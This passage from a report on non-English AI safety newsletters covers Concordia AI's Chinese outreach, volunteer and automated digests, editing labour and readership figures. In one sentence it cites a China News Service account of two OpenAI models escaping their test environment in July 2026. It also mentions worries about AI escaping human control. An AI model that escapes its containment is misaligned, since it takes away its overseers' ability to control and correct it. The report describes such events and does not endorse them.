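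Chinese outlets also interpret AI safety in ways that a specialist might want to answer. A 2026 editorial by the Chinese business news organisation Yicai, *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* ("Explaining AI safety scientifically and protecting the healthy development of the AI ecosystem"), divides public worry about AI into two kinds. The first is the fear that AI will escape human control, which Yicai likens to early anxiety about steam engines and cars and says is no reason to slow down. The second is unease about AI agents taking part in daily life, which Yicai treats largely as a problem of property rights: who owns personal data, who may profit from it, and who is liable when a person and an AI agent act together. Readers in China will recognise the legal questions, but the editorial answers the concern about control only with an analogy. A specialist could explain why researchers think a system that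 pursues goals differs from a steam engine.

Writing for the Chinese public doesn't seem to be Concordia AI's main business, though it is the obvious organization to do it. When Tse outlined its work for The Cognitive Revolution, he described safety standards, companies' safety practices and international meetings but didn't mention articles for the public. Such articles probably support these other activities.

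In an early example, Concordia translated a number of English works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, to advertise a lecture series by Western researchers such as Paul Christiano and Max Tegmark. A Concordia research analyst called it China's first lecture series on alignment. The analyst was answering a question from jskatt in 2022, just after the series finished, in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions*. Concordia has since produced original work that could provide material for its Chinese articles, including a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

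The reach of Concordia AI's Official Account is unknown because neither its follower count nor its total article views are public. Concordia AI has displayed a count of "over 1,000" subscribers for its English newsletter, but that newsletter has a different readership.

A specialist in China also faces the same limits as Wall Street News. Another participant in jskatt's thread pointed out that anyone translating such material into Chinese has to keep the censors from blocking it. Translators can still publish a good deal, since the Chinese versions of Amodei's essay kept his arguments about losing control of AI. But Concordia could hardly build a reputation on restoring what others cut. An editor abroad could print the missing paragraph, but would have to avoid WeChat or risk Tencent deleting the article.

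### The charge of repeating Western ideas

Some people doubted that such an editor had a Chinese community to serve. In a post on the forum LessWrong in late April 2023, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, the pseudonymous Lao Mein (2023) reported that China's online forums on AI safety consisted mostly of expatriates and people living outside the country. They wrote mainly in English, he said, and were "just repeating/translating Western AI Safety concepts". If he was right, translators were working for people who could have read the originals. He considered Concordia, under its Chinese name Anyuan, the only significant safety group, and knew of just one group doing technical alignment research, which was funded by its founder.

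Lao Mein gave very little evidence. He didn't link to the forums or count their members and posts, and one commenter complained of "~0 evidence", for instance from Chinese newspapers. Another commenter replied that the Chinese magazine *Sanlian Lifeweek* had recently published an interview with them about AI safety. The commenter said the interview had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, and that a few readers had got in touch afterwards to express interest.

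The interview shows that a Chinese magazine could find a large audience for AI safety, which helps correct the picture of a few expatriates talking among themselves. It doesn't show that the forums were producing their own ideas. The positive comments are weak evidence because WeChat accounts often restrict comments. The number of views is also consistent with a remark elsewhere in the discussion that people in China talk about AI safety, think about it briefly and then mostly forget it. The readers who wrote in are better evidence of lasting interest, but there were only a few of them.

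Expatriates were not the only people who borrowed from the West. According to the Concordia analyst who replied to jskatt, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists who advised the Chinese government on AI strategy, published an article with colleagues in 2021 on the risks of artificial general intelligence. Their summary of possible approaches to alignment drew on *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, treats Gao's paper as an early sign that some of China's most influential scientists were thinking about catastrophic risks. Influential people can evidently take up Western concepts by repeating them, so an idea's origin is a poor measure of whether translating it was worthwhile.

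Lao Mein's description is now out of date. Less than two months after his post, Concordia AI co-hosted a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment at a major Beijing conference, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua and Peking University. In February 2025 leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace to Chinese experts worried about catastrophic risk. By that October Concordia had counted about 31 groups in China that had published several papers on AI safety. This figure isn't comparable with Lao Mein's count of one, because he counted only technical alignment research, while AI safety also includes work such as making models reliable when they meet unusual inputs.

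Official and commercial interest has also grown. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and about AI's biological risks. In October it reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a new safety department. By December the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) thought the Chinese industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue (*The AI arms race has a new front*).

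Chinese journalists can now also report on AI safety through Chinese experts. In *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* ("AI safety risks come to the fore as experts discuss 'getting AI to do good'"), the China News Service reporters 招, 刘 and 孔 (2026) used the escape of two OpenAI models from their test environment in July 2026 to introduce a forum held in Beijing that month. At the forum, the roboticist Chen Xiaoping warned that combining opaque models with agents that can act makes it unclear who is responsible for accidents. Zeng Yi of Renmin University said his team had catalogued 176 kinds of harmful human behaviour and had so far seen fewer than 30 of them in large models. A Chinese editor could explain and question that finding without translating anything.

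## What editors report about labour, automation and readership

Producing a newsletter involves monitoring sources, selecting and checking stories, writing them up, sometimes translating the result, and sending it to readers.

### Which steps need local knowledge

Some newsletters need more local knowledge than others to follow the news. CeSIA takes most of its news items from the English-language press, so almost anyone who reads English could collect them. Chinese news is harder to follow. *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, which introduces a fortnightly English newsletter from the American non-profit Safe AI Forum, explains that several agencies share regulation in China and that hardly any organisation could take in all the documents. The newsletter's editors therefore read government filings, standards and company releases in Chinese.

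Selecting and checking stories requires a memory of what officials usually say, although anyone with patience and the right language can compare a figure with the original report. After a Chinese leader called competition in AI a "gray rhino" in January 2025, Concordia AI pointed out that top officials rarely use the term for a specific risk, and that when they had used it about finance, government action had tended to follow. Only someone who had followed Chinese financial policy would know that the phrase was newsworthy. When the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018 in April 2025, Concordia AI noted that the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a computer vision expert who has rarely discussed large models in public. This suggested that the leadership was interested in more than chatbots.

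Writers need to know what their readers have already heard of, and translators need to know which local term a profession uses. Distribution also takes some local knowledge, since a Chinese editor who relied on email would miss the readers on WeChat.

### Staff with other duties

In 2023 Concordia AI planned to publish its English newsletter about every two weeks. It took three years to reach that pace.

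| Numbered issues | Period | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| #1 to #19 | August 2023 to 2 April 2025 | about a month |
| #19 to #24 | April to December 2025 | about 7 weeks |
| #24 to #28 | December 2025 to 10 September 2026 | about 10 weeks |
| #28 to #31 | 10 September to 29 October 2026 | 16 days |

The starting date of #1 and the date of #24 are estimates based on the events they cover, but an error of a week or two would change little.

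Concordia AI has twice attributed a delay in its newsletter to its other work. *AI Safety in China #4* was delayed in autumn 2023 because staff had been finishing a long report on the state of AI safety in China, and Concordia promised to resume fortnightly issues. Issue #19 had to cover January to March 2025 because of the Paris AI summit and "other research projects", and Concordia hoped to return to a monthly schedule.

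Footnotes in #4 show that three of its sections drew on the report that had delayed it. The long gap before #28 is partly due to numbering, since Concordia AI published seven unnumbered posts between 22 May and 12 August 2026, including a new edition of the report and news from the World AI Conference. Subscribers would have had posts to read in most months, though not a regular digest.

Gabriel Wagner, who wrote or co-wrote all four of the autumn Briefs, has other duties. Concordia AI listed him in late 2025 as a researcher on international AI governance who had just spoken at a round table in Beijing. No further issue had appeared by 24 November 2026, nearly four weeks after Brief #31.

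CeSIA's schedule is harder to reconstruct. It published at least six issues between the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and the end of July, including two in May, an average of at least one a month. Each issue has also become more work. The subtitles of most 2026 issues mention an English version, which has to be produced and checked, while the subtitle of the late 2025 issue on European rules mentions none.

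The Center for AI Safety runs a steadier operation. It once described its digest as weekly, and in March 2026 it advertised for an editor. From 21 July to 24 November 2026 it published ten issues exactly fourteen days apart, all with Laura Hiscott as the first-named writer. This is most likely because someone there has the newsletter as a main task. An organisation as small as CeSIA would struggle to spare someone for that.

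### Volunteers and lone writers

AI Safety Türkiye, a community that depends entirely on volunteers, kept to its schedule better than Concordia's staff. It publishes a monthly digest in Turkish and claims "22 uninterrupted issues". Its *Newsletter* page lists 22 issues in 22 calendar months, from 14 May 2024 to 10 February 2026. Most are dated the second Tuesday of the month, which suggests a fixed deadline.

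The only irregularity is that August 2025 has two issues, dated the 10th and the 12th, and September has none. The second August date is probably a mistake, because one of that issue's headline stories is Anthropic's scanning of conversations for questions about nuclear weapons, which the company announced only later that month. If the issue came out in September, the volunteers didn't miss a month in nearly two years.

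AI Safety Türkiye seems to have put its newsletter ahead of other jobs. In *Newsletter 4* (August 2024), the group appealed for help with web development, writing, research and events. It told readers in *Newsletter 7* that November that its website was still under development, and repeated the notice in *Newsletter 10* in February 2025.

The run may have ended, however. In June 2026 the list still stopped at February. That spring the group published a three-part analysis of the system card for Claude Mythos (the developer's own report on the model's abilities and risks) and began a new series on careers. Perhaps these long articles took up the time that had gone into the newsletter, or perhaps nobody updated the list.

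Nearly all the digest's headline stories are international, such as OpenAI's restructuring or California's AI laws, and none concerns Turkish law or a Turkish company. This probably made the digest easier to sustain, because the volunteers could work from English sources that other people had already sifted. At least some of the intended readers could presumably have managed with an English digest, since the announcements include a research fellowship in London and an online course for economists from BlueDot Impact, a British organisation, and both would require good English.

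Osmani took on a heavier schedule alone. When he announced *AI Safety en Castellano* at the start of 2026, he committed to a weekly post for three months and called it his main project for the year. He planned to begin with basic concepts, a sensible choice for one person because an explanation of alignment doesn't go out of date in a week or require daily monitoring.

Osmani's announcement is evidence that he planned thirteen posts, but not that he published them. *ENAIS AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter Spanish Edition* lists him as one of two facilitators for an online course in Spanish in February and March, the same months as the newsletter. He could use the same material for both, but a lone writer has nobody to take over in a busy week. He had asked for suggestions and feedback on drafts. His post drew no comments, but it was on an English-language forum, which is a poor place to find Spanish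 readers.

### Automating the whole process

Horizonte IA avoids the problem of busy weeks by automating most of the work. It publishes every morning in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The system monitors more than 50 sources, and either Claude or ChatGPT selects, summarises and translates the relevant stories. The system sorts them into six areas: transformative AI, safety and risks, governance and policy, social impact, infrastructure and energy, and geopolitics and power. The founder built it on the architecture of an existing English digest and has offered to share the details with people who want versions in other languages.

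The Portuguese edition leads with whatever most affects Portuguese-speaking countries, the Spanish edition with whatever most affects the Hispanic world, and the English edition with the most important story globally. This rule shows that a machine can do more than translate an American digest. But countries that share a language can have different laws. Spain is subject to the EU's AI Act and Mexico is not, so a story that matters greatly in Madrid may be of little practical use in Monterrey. A local editor in either city would not have this conflict. Separate editions for each country would reduce the problem, and would cost an automated service much less than they would cost CeSIA.

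Some of the sources are specialist AI safety newsletters, so the software partly relies on selections human editors have already made. If many newsletters worked this way, they would increasingly summarise one another.

Errors are the greater worry. The founder calls the project early and "rough around the edges", and describes a process with no human check before publication. The French safety policy of METR, an evaluation group, carries a warning about translation errors and contains an example of such an error. Its title distinguishes *sécurité* from *sûreté*, but its text uses *sécurité* both for filtering a model's training data and for protecting the model from theft. A French reader could easily miss that these are different kinds of protection.

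Another passage describes safety research as insufficient to "protect" (*protéger*) the rapid pace of AI progress, when the danger is that progress will outrun safety. The error may come from the English original, but an attentive editor would have caught it in either language. The French text also keeps English jargon such as "uplift" and "backdoors", and some raw footnote codes. METR published this as a draft for specialists in 2025, and newer models presumably translate better, but a reader without the English text would struggle to detect mistakes like these.

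Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when a newsletter publishes many items. For example, a hypothetical daily digest with one story in each of six areas, in three languages, would publish 18 items a day, or 6,570 a year. If 1% of them contained a serious mistake, readers would get about 66 such items a year, more than one a week. At the same error rate, a monthly newsletter with 14 items per issue would have one or two a year.

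The founder is also developing Radar IA, a weekly briefing for non-technical readers that explains each story through an analogy from popular culture. These texts would be harder to check, because an editor can compare a number with its source but has to understand the subject to spot a misleading analogy.

### The hours in a year

Software can also write a draft for a person to check, which should save time while keeping human judgement. None of these editors has published how many hours they work, so all the hours in the following example are assumptions. The example is a single experienced editor who produces 26 issues a year in a national language, each with an English version.

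| Step | Hours per issue, by hand | Hours per issue, machine drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4 | 0.5 |
| Selection | 1 | 1 |
| Checking | 3 | 4 |
| Writing | 7 | 2 |
| Translation into English | 4 | 1 |
| Distribution | 1 | 1 |
| Total per issue | 20 | 9.5 |
| Total per year | 520 | 247 |

Producing the newsletter by hand takes about fifteen 35-hour weeks, roughly a third of a full-time job. Machine drafting saves 273 hours. Checking is the only step that takes longer, because an editor who didn't write the summary may not have read the source.

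The saving depends heavily on how long checking takes. If the editor reads every source in full and checking takes nine hours instead of four, the yearly total rises to 377 hours. With no checking, it falls to 143. A tired volunteer will be tempted to skip checking, particularly because readers can't tell from a fluent text whether anyone has checked it. The example leaves out the time needed to build the software and repair it when a source changes its website.

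In 2024, CeSIA gave half of one employee's time to all its public awareness work, which is the closest published figure for the labour a newsletter takes. Writing a newsletter on the scale of the example by hand would have taken most of that time.

### Subscribers and views

The newsletters with published subscriber counts are all in English. Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), an issue of the American non-profit's monthly newsletter, gives its own subscriber count. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, keeps a copy of a Concordia AI newsletter page that displayed a count.

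| Newsletter | Type | Subscribers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | English digest | over 70,000 | December 2025 |
| ChinaTalk | General newsletter about China | 65,000 | end of 2025 |
| Center for AI Safety | English digest | over 23,000 | May 2026 |
| Concordia AI | Outward newsletter | over 1,000 | April 2026 |

No such figure seems to be public for CeSIA's newsletter, AI Safety Türkiye's, *AI Safety en Castellano* or Horizonte IA. The figures in the table can't be used to estimate them, because language is only one influence on the size of a readership. *AI Safety in China* and ChinaTalk both explain China in English, yet ChinaTalk may have as many as 65 times the subscribers. ChinaTalk covers chips, defence and elite politics as well as AI. In 2025 it was in its eighth year and published more than 150 editions, and its founder had worked on it full time for three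 years.

Subscriber counts are also a poor guide to how many people read an issue. Concordia's four Briefs of September and October 2026 averaged about 16 likes each on Substack, with a range of 12 to 20. The Center for AI Safety's seven issues from September to November averaged 33, only twice as many, from a list that may be about twenty times as long. Likes are a crude measure, since colleagues can click too and most readers never do. But the comparison suggests that a small specialist list can have a larger proportion of committed readers, which matters if the aim is to inform a few hundred officials and journalists.

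CeSIA's largest published audience figure is more than three million views, for the YouTube video it contributed to. CeSIA calculated that this was almost 10% of French YouTube users, assuming half the population uses YouTube. The arithmetic is about right, but it counts every view as a different person in France. Some people will have watched twice, and French speakers in Belgium, Quebec or Senegal could also watch.

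Someone can be counted as a video viewer after watching for less than a minute, and as a newsletter subscriber without ever opening an issue. A newsletter's total openings over a year would be more comparable with video views, but would still count the same people many times. A newsletter with 1,000 subscribers and 26 issues a year, each opened by an assumed 40% of subscribers, would have 10,400 openings a year, a tiny fraction of three million. Those openings could come from as few as 400 people who each read about AI safety every fortnight for a year.

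The video's audience also belonged to the YouTuber, who could move on to another subject the following week. CeSIA can write to its subscribers again when the Commission starts to enforce the AI Act or a parliamentary hearing approaches. But a video can send people to a newsletter. If one view in a thousand had led to a subscription, CeSIA would have gained 3,000 readers. It could find the real number by comparing its subscriber list before and after the video appeared.
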